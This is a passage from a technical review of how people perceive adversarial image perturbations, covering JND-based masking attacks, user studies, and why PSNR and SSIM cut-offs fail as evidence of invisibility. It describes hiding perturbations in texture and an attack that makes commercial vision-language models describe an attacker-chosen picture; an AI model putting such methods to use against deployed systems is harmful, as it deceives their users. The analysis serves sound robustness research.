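A JND map replaces the single limit of an L-infinity budget with a separate limit for each pixel, which turns the cube of allowed perturbations into a box with sides of different lengths. These limits still don't account for how changes in neighbouring pixels combine.

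### Attacks that move changes into texture

Croce and Hein use a simpler map in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They take the standard deviation of each colour value and its two neighbours, once along the row and once along the column. On CIFAR-10, a value may change by at most a fraction of itself equal to 0.4 times the square root of the smaller standard deviation, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A value of 128 on the usual 0 to 255 scale can change by about 5 levels if the smaller standard deviation is 2.5 levels, and by 16 if it is 25 levels. The three colours of a pixel rise or fall together, which alters its brightness more than its hue.

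Taking the smaller of the two variations protects straight edges, where changes are easy to spot. Along a level horizon between sky at grey 200 and land at grey 100, the grey level is constant along each row, so the limit is zero. The texture filter in the JND map has a response of 100 there, which gives a texture term of 10 levels with the constant used above. The striped grass is constant along each column, so its limit is also zero under Croce and Hein's rule, compared with 11 levels in the JND map. Real grass is less regular, and the rule would permit changes in most of it.

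Other attacks use a map only to decide where the changes go. *AdvJND* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) squares the larger of a texture term and a luminance term at each pixel. It then rescales the squares so that the largest equals the ordinary budget, and divides any value below half the budget by four. It discards the absolute thresholds because the squared values would otherwise be too small for a successful attack. In one set of examples the budget is 0.1, or 25.5 levels. If the grass in the worked example were the most textured part of the picture, it would change by the full 25.5 levels, more than three times its threshold of 8 under this version of the map. The sky would change by 2.2 levels, less than half its threshold.

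Wang and colleagues multiply the thresholds by 2.2 to 2.35 so that their attacks succeed about as often as ordinary attacks with a budget of 14 levels. This allows changes of 10 or 11 levels in the example sky, where the mapped threshold is 4.7. By their model, the perturbations should be visible, and the volunteers who rated them saw distortion.

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, apply the idea to adversarial patches, attacks that may change one region of the picture by any amount. Their software searches for a place that affects the classifier's output and has enough local variation to hide changes. It then computes the patch, penalising changes to pixels in smooth areas. The patch covers 14% of the picture.

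Some of these papers tested people, and others relied on what their authors could see.

| Attack | Who judged | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | The authors | Example images | They call the changes imperceivable |
| Zhang and colleagues | The authors | Enlarged examples | Less noise in smooth regions |
| Ho and Wookey | The authors | 100 CIFAR-10 images | Better on some, worse on others |
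| Wang and colleagues | 10 volunteers | Rate quality from 1 to 5, original shown | About 3, against about 2 for ordinary attacks |
| Liu and colleagues | 60 participants | Rate visibility from 0 to 10, original shown | Less visible than two other few-pixel attacks |
| Dutta and Zhang | 28 people with machine-learning experience | Pick the altered image of a pair, or call both clean or both altered | 4.2% correct, against 94.5% for a patch limited to 16/255 |

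The ratings support masking as a way to make attacks less visible, but they do not show that the attacks are invisible. On Wang and colleagues' scale, 3 means acceptable distortion and 5 means almost imperceptible distortion. A second version of their attack, which also sets its limits by frequency, scored between 3.6 and 3.8. Liu and colleagues' scores rank the attacks but do not give a threshold for any of them.

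Dutta and Zhang's study gives the most direct evidence. Participants who were unsure could answer that both images were clean, so the 4.2% detection rate may understate what they could have detected in a forced choice. This weakens the comparison between the two patches less, because the same people, under the same instructions, nearly always spotted a patch that kept every change within 16 levels and rarely spotted one that had no such limit.

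Masking also requires enough texture in the image. Ho and Wookey let FGSM alter only pixels that differed from their neighbours. In pictures with little texture, few pixels qualified, so the attack had to change them by large amounts, and some results looked worse than those from ordinary FGSM. Croce and Hein's attack fooled standard classifiers 50% to 70% of the time, less often than common attacks without such limits.

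Watermarking, which hides information in a picture for a detector to find later, faces a similar problem. Photo agencies use it to mark the source of news pictures. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes the aim as a mark that people cannot perceive but an algorithm can reliably detect. A designer can use a JND map to strengthen the mark in textured areas such as grass and weaken it in smooth areas such as sky. The designer also has more freedom than an attacker, who has to use patterns that affect the classifier. A watermark detector can look for any pattern the designer chooses, including the fine noise that JND maps handle best.

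### Where the maps can fail

Just-noticeable-difference (JND) maps come from image compression and video coding, where researchers usually want to know how much detail an encoder can discard before quality suffers. Ho and Wookey suggest that hiding adversarial perturbations may require different models, which researchers would have to test on people. Compression errors and simple noise are mostly fine-grained and irregular, but an attack may produce a pattern that is coarse and regular.

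The maps also assume an unstated viewing condition. The formula's threshold of 3 levels at mid-grey is close to the 2.7 levels that the contrast sensitivity function gives for the finest stripes on an ordinary desktop screen. If the viewer enlarges the picture eight times, the threshold for those stripes falls to about 0.3 levels, but the map still gives 3 because it uses only the pixel values.

Coarse perturbations cause the same error without any enlargement. On that desktop screen, the blades of grass repeat 10 times per degree. An attack could add stripes 8 pixels wide, which repeat 2.5 times per degree, and use the full 11.4 levels that the map allows. Their contrast would be about 60 times the threshold on a plain background. If the grass raised that threshold tenfold, the upper end of what Wilson and colleagues report, the stripes would still have about six times the contrast needed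 to be visible. The grass would probably raise the threshold by less than that, because its frequency is two octaves higher than that of the stripes.

Changes can also form a visible shape even when each stays within its limit. In the example sky, raising every pixel on the left by 4.7 levels and lowering every pixel on the right by the same amount would create an edge with a contrast of 5%, about ten times the lowest threshold on the sensitivity curve. This edge would be within the map's limits, just as random noise of the same size would be. Dutta and Zhang acknowledge a related problem in their method, which updates each pixel independently of its neighbours and can leave single pixels unnaturally bright or dark.

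## Experiments on when people notice a perturbation

A JND map predicts what people will notice, but researchers can also measure this directly by showing people adversarial noise of a known size and recording when they see it. Few have done so, and their results differ widely. At a budget of 8 levels, participants flagged more than 80% of the perturbed images in one recent study and 27% in another. The older experiment by Sen and colleagues is a better place to start because the same people judged many kinds of change on the same screens.

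### Ten changes to three photographs

Sen and colleagues used 299×299-pixel photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, familiar from earlier papers on adversarial examples. They changed each photograph in ten ways. Two of the changes were adversarial patterns computed with FGSM and PGD against the Inception V3 classifier. The other eight changed a chosen set of colour values by equal amounts, raising values below 128 and lowering the rest. The sets contained 1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203 values. Some included only red values, and others included all three colours. The changed values formed a central rectangle, were scattered at random or surrounded the animal's eyes.

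Participants set their own thresholds using the method of adjustment. Each trial began with the unaltered photograph. Participants pressed the right arrow key to strengthen the change by one step or the left arrow key to weaken it, and submitted the picture once it looked just noticeably different from the original. They could return to the original at any time. For the eight artificial changes, each step was one level, up to a maximum of 128, and participants who still saw no difference could give up.

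The steps for the adversarial patterns were finer, about a quarter of a level each for FGSM if it changes all values equally. The software rounded to whole levels, so only about every fourth press changed the picture on the screen. An FGSM threshold of 4 levels therefore has a resolution of one level.

Sen and colleagues used four extra trials to check whether participants were paying attention. In these trials, the picture stayed the same until step 20, when it suddenly became very noisy. They kept only the participants who submitted between steps 18 and 22 in all four, which left 42 of the 68 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. The trials also guarded against false alarms, since anyone who imagined a change at step 6 would have failed. The 42 who remained were probably more careful than ordinary viewers.

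### A test of every p-norm at once

Testing pixel norms one at a time would never rule out all of them, because $p$ can take any value. Sen and colleagues used a test that covers every $p$ at once and doesn't require knowing the right $p$ or radius. A change of $a$ levels to each of $s$ values has norm $a\,s^{1/p}$. If two such changes affect the same number of values, the factor $s^{1/p}$ is the same for both, whatever $p$ is. So if any pixel norm determined what people notice, both changes would become noticeable at the same $a$.

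On the cat, one change affected 288 scattered red values and another affected 288 red values around the eyes. The median thresholds were 62 and 37 levels. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions and can include the people who gave up, gave a p-value of about 0.00001. The limit for significance was 0.0011, because the researchers ran nine tests and wanted an overall error rate of 1%. (The test treats the two sets of answers as coming from different people, although the same 42 people gave both. This probably made it too cautious, since someone with sharp eyes on one trial is likely to have them on the other.)

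Sen and colleagues expected this result because people look at eyes. But clustering the changed values also makes the pattern coarser, which should make it easier to see anywhere in the image. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. The distinction doesn't matter for pixel norms, which depend on neither the location of the changes nor the coarseness of the pattern.

A second comparison, on the panda, showed a difference in the same direction. Changes to 288 scattered red values became noticeable at a median of 57.5 levels, while changes to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, also 288 values, became noticeable at 31. This direction is expected because red supplies only about a fifth of a white pixel's light.

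The third comparison varies how many values are changed. For any finite $p$ above zero, a change that affects more values should become noticeable at a smaller amplitude. On the panda, however, a change to a central square of 101×101 pixels became noticeable at 6 levels, while the same kind of change to the whole image became noticeable only at 9.5 levels. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur. The whole-image change has no such edge and pulls all values towards mid-grey, so it mostly looks like a slight loss of contrast.

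The researchers shuffled the trials once and gave every participant the same order, so practice or fatigue could account for part of the difference in any one of the three comparisons. Practice and fatigue seem unlikely to explain all three differences.

### The ratio of largest to smallest threshold

The test shows that every pixel norm is wrong but not how wrong. For their 2020 paper, Sen and colleagues therefore defined a ratio. Let $a_v$ be the threshold for a change in direction $v$, so that $x_0 + a_v v$ is the photograph with a just noticeable change. For a distance measure $d$,

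$$\kappa(d) = \frac{\max_v d(x_0 + a_v v,\; x_0)}{\min_v d(x_0 + a_v v,\; x_0)}$$

If $d$ matched human vision, every just noticeable change would be equally far from the original and κ would be 1. κ is the measured version of the ratio between the longest and shortest radius in the section on contrast sensitivity. The experiment tests only ten directions, which may not include the most extreme ones, so the true κ is probably larger than the estimate.

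Participants gave up in 13% of all trials and in about half of the trials with a single red value, so Sen and colleagues estimated κ in two ways. The first discards these trials and takes the median of the rest. The second counts them as infinitely high thresholds and takes the first quartile, the value that a quarter of the participants did not exceed.

| Photograph | L2, median | 3-norm, median | L-infinity, median | L2, quartile | 3-norm, quartile | L-infinity, quartile |
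|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 142.6 | 17.8 | 14.0 | 163 | 20.3 | 17.1 |
| Macaw | 95.7 | 11.9 | 14.3 | 45.9 | 5.7 | 21.6 |
| Cat | 89.7 | 11.2 | 14.0 | 61.4 | 7.6 | 24.2 |

The medians for the panda show where these ratios come from. In the next table, the threshold for a single red value is inferred from the published ratios and excludes people who gave up. The L-infinity norm is the threshold in levels.

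| Change to the panda | Values changed | Threshold (levels) | L2 (levels) | 3-norm (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One red value | 1 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| Scattered red values | 288 | 57.5 | 976 | 380 |
| Scattered pixels, all colours | 288 | 31 | 526 | 205 |
| Central square | 30,603 | 6 | 1,050 | 188 |
| Whole image | 268,203 | 9.5 | 4,920 | 613 |
| FGSM | About 268,203 | 4 | 2,070 | 258 |

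The L2 ratio of 142.6 is 4,920 divided by 34.5, so it depends on the change to a single red value. Half the participants never saw that change. If the same was true for the panda image alone, the median threshold including participants who never saw the change is at least 129 levels. The L2 ratio then drops to at most 38, and the L-infinity ratio rises to at least 32 (129/4). Without the single red value, the changes in the table give ratios of 9.4 for L2 and about 14 for L-infinity.

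The figure of 143 therefore overstates how badly L2 does, and the gap between L2 and L-infinity depends mostly on how one treats a dot that half the participants could not find. But even the lowest of these ratios is far from 1. The L2 ratio of 9.4 is close to what the contrast sensitivity function predicts for patterns between 0.5 and 20 cycles per degree, but the experiment used different kinds of changes, so the match may be a coincidence.

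### Visible below 8 levels, invisible above

As described earlier, people noticed FGSM noise on the panda at 4 levels but didn't notice a block of 8×12 pixels on the cat until 35. A budget of 8 levels also fails for other perturbations. People noticed the central square on the panda at 6 levels, which the budget allows. They noticed a square of 101×101 pixels on the cat only at 12, so the budget also excludes versions of that square that people don't notice.

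A defender cannot fix this by choosing a different norm. On the panda photograph, the thresholds were 4 for FGSM and 9.5 for the whole-image change. Both perturbations affect essentially every value, so the ratio between their thresholds is 2.4 in every $p$-norm. Setting a separate budget for each photograph would not fix this either, because both thresholds come from the same photograph.

### Why the 3-norm came closest

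In the 2019 paper, Sen and colleagues also asked which measure is the least bad. They divided each threshold distance by the photograph's size in the same measure and calculated the standard deviation of the results across all participants and directions. The 3-norm had the smallest standard deviation. By κ, the 3-norm did best on the macaw and the cat, and L-infinity did best on the panda.

Under a 3-norm, the threshold would fall with the cube root of the number of values changed. From the 96 scattered pixels to the central square on the panda, that number grows by a factor of 106 and the threshold falls from 31 levels to 6, a factor of 5.2. The expected factor is 4.7 under a 3-norm and 10.3 under an L2 norm, while under an L-infinity norm the threshold would not fall. The exponent of 3 is also similar to the values of 3 to 4 that vision researchers use for pooling across channels.

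The resemblance may not mean much, since the pooling exponents apply to channels rather than pixels. The choice of directions also strongly favors a measure that handles small spots well, because four of the ten directions affected 288 values and two affected only one value. A set of smooth and fine patterns across the whole image would give little reason to prefer one $p$ over another.

Sen and colleagues also tested other measures, and some had a much higher κ than L2. But κ depends on how a measure grows as well as on which changes it treats as equal. Squaring the L2 norm, for example, would raise κ from 143 to about 20,300 while leaving every ball around the photograph unchanged. For one minus SSIM, a score of structural similarity, κ was 27,913 on the panda. This measure grows roughly with the square of the change when changes are small, so a fairer comparison uses its square root. That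 gives a κ of 167, somewhat worse than L2's 143.

The distances between neural-network features, with ratios of about 300 to 850, have a different problem because the researchers took the features from Inception V3, the same network they attacked. FGSM and PGD are designed to change this network's output a lot with little visible change to the image. On the macaw, the median feature distance at threshold was 13.6 for PGD and 1.8 for scattered red values. The experiment shows that the network under attack should not be used to measure visibility, but it provides less evidence about features from other networks.

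The main limits that Sen and colleagues acknowledge are that they used only three photographs and that participants could see the original. In practice, an inspector often doesn't have the original and would then probably notice less. The thresholds of 4, 12 and 35 levels are therefore best read as values for an attentive person who can compare the two images.

### Bird photographs at 1 to 8 levels

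In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people to judge one image at a time. They recruited the participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. The images came from a pool of 1,000 bird photographs at 224×224 pixels, with equal numbers from each of 200 species. Each participant saw ten photographs in the five versions described earlier, from clean to 8 levels. The perturbations came from attacks on one of two classifiers, depending on the version of the survey.

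Participants first saw two examples, each pairing a clean image with a perturbed one. The perturbation was 8 levels in one example and, to show how hard the task could be, 1 level in the other. Participants then had to say whether each image was perturbed.

Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations. They identified most of the perturbed images as altered at 4 levels and above, and more than 80% at 8 levels. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that images perturbed by 8 levels may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks, and that small perturbations are more dangerous.

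Whether this follows depends on the false-alarm rate, which Redgrave and Czajka plot as the value for unperturbed images but do not state in the text. Because so many of the images were perturbed, people may have leaned towards answering "perturbed" when in doubt.

Participants probably flagged few clean images as perturbed. If they almost always missed a change of one level, they could hardly tell those images from clean ones, and should have responded to both in much the same way. Most of the detections at 8 levels would then be real.

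### A 2026 study with far fewer detections

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces M-Attack-V2, an attack that perturbs a photograph until commercial AI models describe a different picture, which the attacker has chosen. The paper includes two small studies with people in an appendix.

In the first experiment, participants looked at 25 clean and 25 perturbed images in random order and labelled each as clean or perturbed. The perturbations had a budget of 8 or 16 levels. The results are averages over ten groups of participants, but Zhao and colleagues do not give the size of the groups.

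| | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed images that people flagged | 27.4% | 42% |
| Clean images that people flagged | 6.9% | 2% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that participants did not flag 58% of the perturbed images at 16 levels, even though they knew to look for perturbations. But they were very reluctant to call any image perturbed, and flagged only 22% of all images at 16 levels when half were perturbed.

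The last row corrects for this by using $d'$, the measure of sensitivity from the section on thresholds. Given these values, the standard model predicts that people asked to pick the perturbed image out of a pair would be right about 73% of the time at 8 levels and 90% at 16. The threshold is usually set at 75% correct, which puts it slightly above 8 levels and well below 16. These estimates are rough, because the published spreads are consistent with a $d'$ of about 0.7 to 1.1 at 8 levels and 1.6 to 2.5 at 16.

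This agrees with the small study of protected face photographs described earlier. If its task is treated as a choice among three images, its scores of 60.8% at 8 levels and 88.3% at 16 correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.9 and 2.1. Most of the difference between 42% and 88% at the same budget comes from the task.

### Choosing 20 images out of 40

In the second study, Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks at a budget of 16 levels. Ten participants each saw 40 perturbed images, ten from each attack. The researchers falsely told them that exactly half of the images were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed.

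| Attack | Images that people picked | Root-mean-square change (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 14.5 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.3 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 11.2 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 9.2 |

Because everyone had to pick 20 of the 40 images, the four percentages would average 50% even if every perturbation were glaring, or if none were visible and people picked at random. The 32% for M-Attack-V2 therefore reflects how conspicuous its perturbations were compared with those of the other attacks, not the share of them that people noticed. If the researchers had replaced AnyAttack with a less conspicuous attack, people would have had to pick more images from the others, and the 32% would have been higher.

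The task does give a useful ranking of the attacks. All four had the same L-infinity budget, yet people picked AnyAttack images nearly three times as often as M-Attack images. The last column converts the L2 figures that Zhao and colleagues publish for each attack, assuming they are averages per value on a 0-to-1 scale. By this measure, SSA-CWA made slightly larger changes than AnyAttack, but people picked its images much less often. With ten participants, the exact gap is uncertain, but the order of these two attacks is probably right.

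### What could explain the disagreement

The two yes/no studies used nearly the same question and the same budget of 8 levels, but their detection rates differ by a factor of three.

| | Redgrave and Czajka | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 330 | 10 groups |
| Images | Birds, 224×224 | Photographs from the NIPS 2017 competition |
| Share of images perturbed | 80% | 50% |
| Examples beforehand | One at 8 levels, one at 1 level | None described |
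| Repeated photographs | Five versions of each | Not stated |
| Flagged at 8 levels | More than 80% | 27.4% |
| False alarms at 8 levels | In a graph only | 6.9% |

**Response bias** is the easiest explanation to test with arithmetic. Suppose participants in both studies were equally sensitive and differed only in how readily they answered "perturbed". The next table gives the sensitivity that an 80% detection rate implies at several false-alarm rates. It also gives the M-Attack-V2 budget at which Zhao and colleagues' participants would have had that sensitivity, assuming sensitivity increases linearly with the budget.

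| False-alarm rate in the bird study | Sensitivity, $d'$ | Equivalent M-Attack-V2 budget (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 18 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 15 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 12 |
| 48% | 0.9 | 8 |

Bias could explain the whole difference between the studies only if participants in the bird study flagged almost half of the clean images. They would then have flagged at least as many of the images perturbed by one level, but Redgrave and Czajka report that people almost always missed those. Bias must still have contributed, because Zhao and colleagues' participants were very cautious. If the false-alarm rate in the bird study was between 10% and 20%, a real difference remains, equivalent to roughly a factor of two in perturbation size.

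The attacks may explain part of that. At a budget of 8 levels, M-Attack-V2 changes a typical value by about 6.4 levels. An attack that used the whole budget would make changes 1.25 times as large, which would account for only part of a factor of two. The arrangement of the changes probably matters more, given how differently people judged the four attacks at 16 levels. However, Zhao and colleagues note that the perturbations in their successful attacks show shapes from the target picture, and coarse shapes should be easier to see than fine noise unless viewers take them for part of the scene. Redgrave and Czajka do not specify which attack they used for the survey, so comparing the patterns would require asking them for the images.

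The photographs differ too. Pictures of birds often have plain sky, water or blurred leaves in the background, where there is little texture to hide noise. In the worked example of the JND map, the threshold was 4.7 levels in smooth sky and 11.4 in grass, so a difference in backgrounds alone could produce a factor of two. The size of the images on the screen, which neither group reports, could do the same. Doubling the size halves the frequency of every pattern, which makes the finest stripes about four times easier to see on an ordinary desktop screen.

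Participants in the bird study had also seen an example of an 8-level perturbation next to a clean image, so they knew what to look for. They saw each bird five times, so they could compare a noisy version with their memory of a cleaner one, much as Sen and colleagues' participants could compare a perturbed image with the original. Access to a reference may help explain why those participants noticed FGSM on the panda at 4 levels. It probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the study of face photographs also used pairs of images and its threshold was still above 8 levels.

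On this evidence, response bias explains part of the gap, and the backgrounds, the attacks and the examples are all plausible causes of the rest. Researchers could separate these possible causes by showing both sets of images to the same people, with and without examples. Until someone does, 4 levels and 8 levels are both defensible thresholds for noise across a whole photograph, but 4 levels is the safer choice for calling a perturbation imperceptible.

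### The question and the baseline

The wording of the question also matters. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people judged whether single images were "natural and realistic", and they accepted 77% of the images that PGD had perturbed with a budget of 16 levels. This result is compatible with a high detection rate, because a viewer can see grain in a photograph of a street sign and still find the photograph realistic. It also doesn't show how much the perturbations reduced acceptance, because all the images were adversarial and the same people might have accepted only 80% of clean photographs.

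Quan (2020), in *Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks*, did measure how often people call clean images perturbed, as a baseline. In the study, 165 people judged 20 clean images and 800 adversarial versions of them, with five judgments per image. The attacks gradually reduce the perturbation over many thousands of steps. After 50,000 steps of one of them, the Boundary Attack, people called the adversarial images perturbed almost as often as the clean ones, which is better evidence of invisibility than a low detection rate alone. But the clean images received only 100 judgments in total, so the baseline could easily be off by several percentage points.

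Quan also found that the attack with the smallest L2 distance was not the one that people noticed least. In his example, a squirrel with a visible colour distortion on its neck is closer to the original than a cleaner-looking version. If his distances are mean squares on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical change was about 4 levels in the distorted version and 7 in the cleaner one.

*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, the 2022 study of monkey neurons, controlled for bias more thoroughly. Participants reported whether two successive images were identical. The researchers estimated the rates of true and false detections in each session and corrected for bias before averaging. One trial in ten showed two obviously different pictures to identify participants who were not paying attention.

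A brief search found no study that measures detection thresholds for adversarial perturbations on a calibrated screen at a fixed viewing distance. The laboratory experiments with named monitors were designed for other purposes. Such a measurement would not be difficult, because Legge and Foley's procedure for gratings would also work for adversarial noise. All the thresholds in this section come from screens whose brightness, gamma and glare nobody recorded.

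## The evidence behind claims of imperceptibility

Papers that call a perturbation imperceptible differ widely in the evidence they offer, and many offer none. In a 2020 study, Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, about 50% used it because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

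The survey takes up two sentences of the introduction. Sen and colleagues do not list the papers or explain how they found and sorted them. A paper with a norm copied from earlier work and a claim of invisibility could belong to either of the first two groups. It is also unclear how many of the 27 papers contain a claim of invisibility at all, since researchers may use a norm only to compare a new defence with an old one. The percentages are best read as a rough picture of well-known papers from before 2020. They fit the history of the standard budgets, none of which came from a measurement of visibility.

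### Looking at the pictures

Most of the early claims rested on the researchers' own inspection, and they usually didn't explain how they did it. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) describe their method in more detail in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. They attacked three classifiers on ImageNet photographs using FGSM and the older optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues, then scaled the perturbations up and down and looked at a few hundred of the results to estimate when the changes became visible.

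| Attack | Average change when visible | Largest change when visible |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation method | 15 | 100 |
| FGSM | 15 | 15 |

The figures are presumably in levels. The L-infinity value of 100 applies only to the optimisation method, which concentrates its changes on the main object, so it is not a general limit. FGSM spreads its changes evenly, so at an L-infinity norm of 100 it would be nearly seven times as strong as the pattern that Luo and colleagues could already see. The two attacks became visible at the same average change.

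Luo and colleagues call these values rough and heavily dependent on the image and the classifier. Their criterion for the optimisation method was also lenient. They chose the size above which the perturbation was slightly visible in almost all cases, so many perturbations must have been visible at smaller sizes. If they judged FGSM the same way, this would help explain why their value for it is nearly four times the 4 levels at which people noticed it on the panda.

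Luo and colleagues use the estimate to support their conclusion that some images have no imperceptible adversarial perturbation. With perturbations of up to about 15 levels, the correct label was still among the classifiers' top five predictions for 10% to 20% of the images. A stricter visibility limit would strengthen the conclusion, since smaller perturbations fool the classifiers less often.

Authors who inspect their own images can err in either direction. They know that the picture has changed and have often seen the pattern magnified, which makes it easier to find. But they also decide when to stop looking, and may stop too soon. Without clean images mixed in, they cannot tell how often they would report a perturbation that was not there.

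### PSNR cut-offs

A numerical cut-off seems more objective. The most common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the root-mean-square change in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{root-mean-square change in levels}}$$

Smaller changes give higher values. Changing every value by 8 levels gives 30.07 dB, and halving the change adds about 6 dB.

Nakajima, Maeda and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples*, treat changes to an image as invisible if PSNR is above 40 dB and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, is above 0.985. Their defence protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by combining each image with a brain scan of a person looking at it. The scans come from one person who saw only unaltered photographs, so the defence pairs an attacked image with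 the scan for its clean original. This is realistic only if the attacked image would have produced much the same brain activity, so the defence depends on the assumption that the changes are invisible.

To support this assumption, Nakajima and colleagues show examples that look identical and report that average scores at a budget of 2/255 met both conditions for every attack. They credit the two cut-offs to an earlier study but do not say what distortions, observers or screens were used to set them. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether the cut-offs apply to adversarial noise.

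The PSNR condition could not have failed. If no value changes by more than 2 levels, the root-mean-square change is at most 2 levels and the PSNR is at least 42.1 dB. The same calculation gives the lowest possible PSNR for other budgets:

| Budget | Image | Lowest possible PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 2/255 | Any | 42.1 |
| L-infinity 4/255 | Any | 36.1 |
| L-infinity 8/255 | Any | 30.1 |
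| L-infinity 16/255 | Any | 24.0 |
| L2 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | 40.9 |
| L2 3 | ImageNet at 224×224 | 42.2 |

A PSNR cut-off of 40 dB allows a root-mean-square change of 2.55 levels, and a cut-off of 30 dB allows 8.06. Anyone who used 30 dB would therefore count every perturbation within 8/255 as invisible, although people can see some of them. Every perturbation within either standard L2 budget would pass at 40 dB.

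Nakajima and colleagues may well be right that most of their perturbations are hard to see, since 2 levels is half the threshold found in an experiment with people for FGSM on the panda. PSNR adds nothing to that evidence, because for images of a given size it is only the L2 norm on a different scale. A PSNR cut-off is therefore an L2 budget and has the weaknesses described earlier.

### What an average can hide

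PSNR averages the squared change over the whole image, so an image with a large change in a small area can still meet a PSNR threshold. The next table shows how much each value in that area can change if the rest of the image stays the same.

| Share of the image that changes | Largest change at 40 dB (levels) | Largest change at 30 dB (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.55 | 8.06 |
| 10% | 8.06 | 25.5 |
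| 1% | 25.5 | 80.6 |
| 0.1% | 80.6 | 255 |

In a 299×299 image, a square covering 1% of the area is about 30 pixels wide. On a background of grey 128, raising that square by 25 levels makes it almost 50% brighter than its surroundings on a screen with a gamma of 2.2. Anyone would notice the square, but the image would still meet a 40 dB PSNR threshold.

SSIM also averages over the image, but it takes some account of texture. It compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows and then averages the results, with 1 meaning that the images are identical. For noise that is unrelated to the picture and leaves its average brightness unchanged, the score of one window is about

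$$\frac{2\sigma^2 + 58.5}{2\sigma^2 + s^2 + 58.5}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the original picture in that window and $s$ is that of the noise, both in levels. The 58.5 comes from the usual settings for 8-bit images.

| Noise (levels) | Plain grey | Light texture, σ = 10 | Stronger texture, σ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| 8 | 0.478 | 0.802 | 0.953 |

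Unlike the PSNR condition, the SSIM condition can fail at a budget of 2 levels. A cut-off of 0.985, applied to each window separately, would be a fairly sensible limit for fine noise. It would allow 0.9 levels on plain grey, close to the threshold of less than one level calculated earlier, and 4.5 levels in the stronger texture, close to the 4 levels measured on the panda's fur. The agreement may be partly luck, since SSIM does not account for the screen or the viewing distance.

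Averaging removes most of this benefit. Suppose a plain grey 299×299 image contains a 20×20-pixel patch in which random noise moves each pixel up or down by 38 levels. The patch touches only 0.8% of the 7×7 windows that Sen and colleagues used, so the SSIM of the whole image is still above 0.99. The PSNR is just above 40 dB. The image therefore passes both cut-offs, although the noise has a contrast of nearly 60%. Nakajima and colleagues then average again over all the images for each attack, so even an image that fails badly may not show up in the result.

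### Reporting scores without claiming invisibility

*RAID* also reports similarity scores for its adversarial images, but does not use them to make claims about what people can see. The dataset contains 216,000 adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, at budgets of 8, 16 and 32 levels. The scores are SSIM and LPIPS. LPIPS measures the distance between two images using the features of a neural network, so lower values mean more similar images.

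| Budget | Mean SSIM | Mean LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

According to the paper, a low LPIPS distance shows that an image is less distorted but doesn't establish that people cannot see the change. The paper therefore does not call the perturbations imperceptible. It describes those at 16 and 32 levels as bounded, worst-case perturbations that introduce clearly measurable structural changes. The introduction is worded less carefully and still calls attackers' modifications often imperceptible.

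The choice of cut-off also affects whether a perturbation counts as imperceptible. At 8/255, every *RAID* image would pass a PSNR cut-off of 30 dB, but few are likely to reach an SSIM cut-off of 0.985, because their mean SSIM is 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.07.

*RAID* is nearly as useful without the claim of imperceptibility, because it tests whether detectors fail. Someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph may not mind a little grain, so a detector that fails on a slightly noisy image has a real weakness.

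### Ratings beside the original

Fezza and colleagues asked people to rate perturbed images and then tested which scores agreed with the ratings. They made 360 adversarial images by applying six attacks at five strengths to 12 ImageNet photographs. In the laboratory described earlier, 18 observers saw each image with its original on the left. They rated the difference from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible), with 4 meaning perceptible but not annoying.

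The researchers compared the average ratings with 15 image-quality scores and three pixel norms. The rank correlation measures how closely the order of the images by score matches the observers' order, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion, the best score | 0.973 |
| L2 | 0.958 |
| PSNR | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L0 | 0.915 |
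| L-infinity | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable and that the quality scores are a solid alternative. Their results support this for L-infinity, but hardly for L2, which ranked the images better than 13 of the 15 scores. L2 and PSNR have the same rank correlation because all the images were the same size, so a larger L2 norm always meant a lower PSNR. PSNR did better on another measure, which first fits a curve to the ratings, but that difference reflects how well the curve fitted, not extra information about the images.

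The poor result for L-infinity is consistent with what Luo and colleagues found when they compared an attack that concentrates its changes with one that spreads them evenly.

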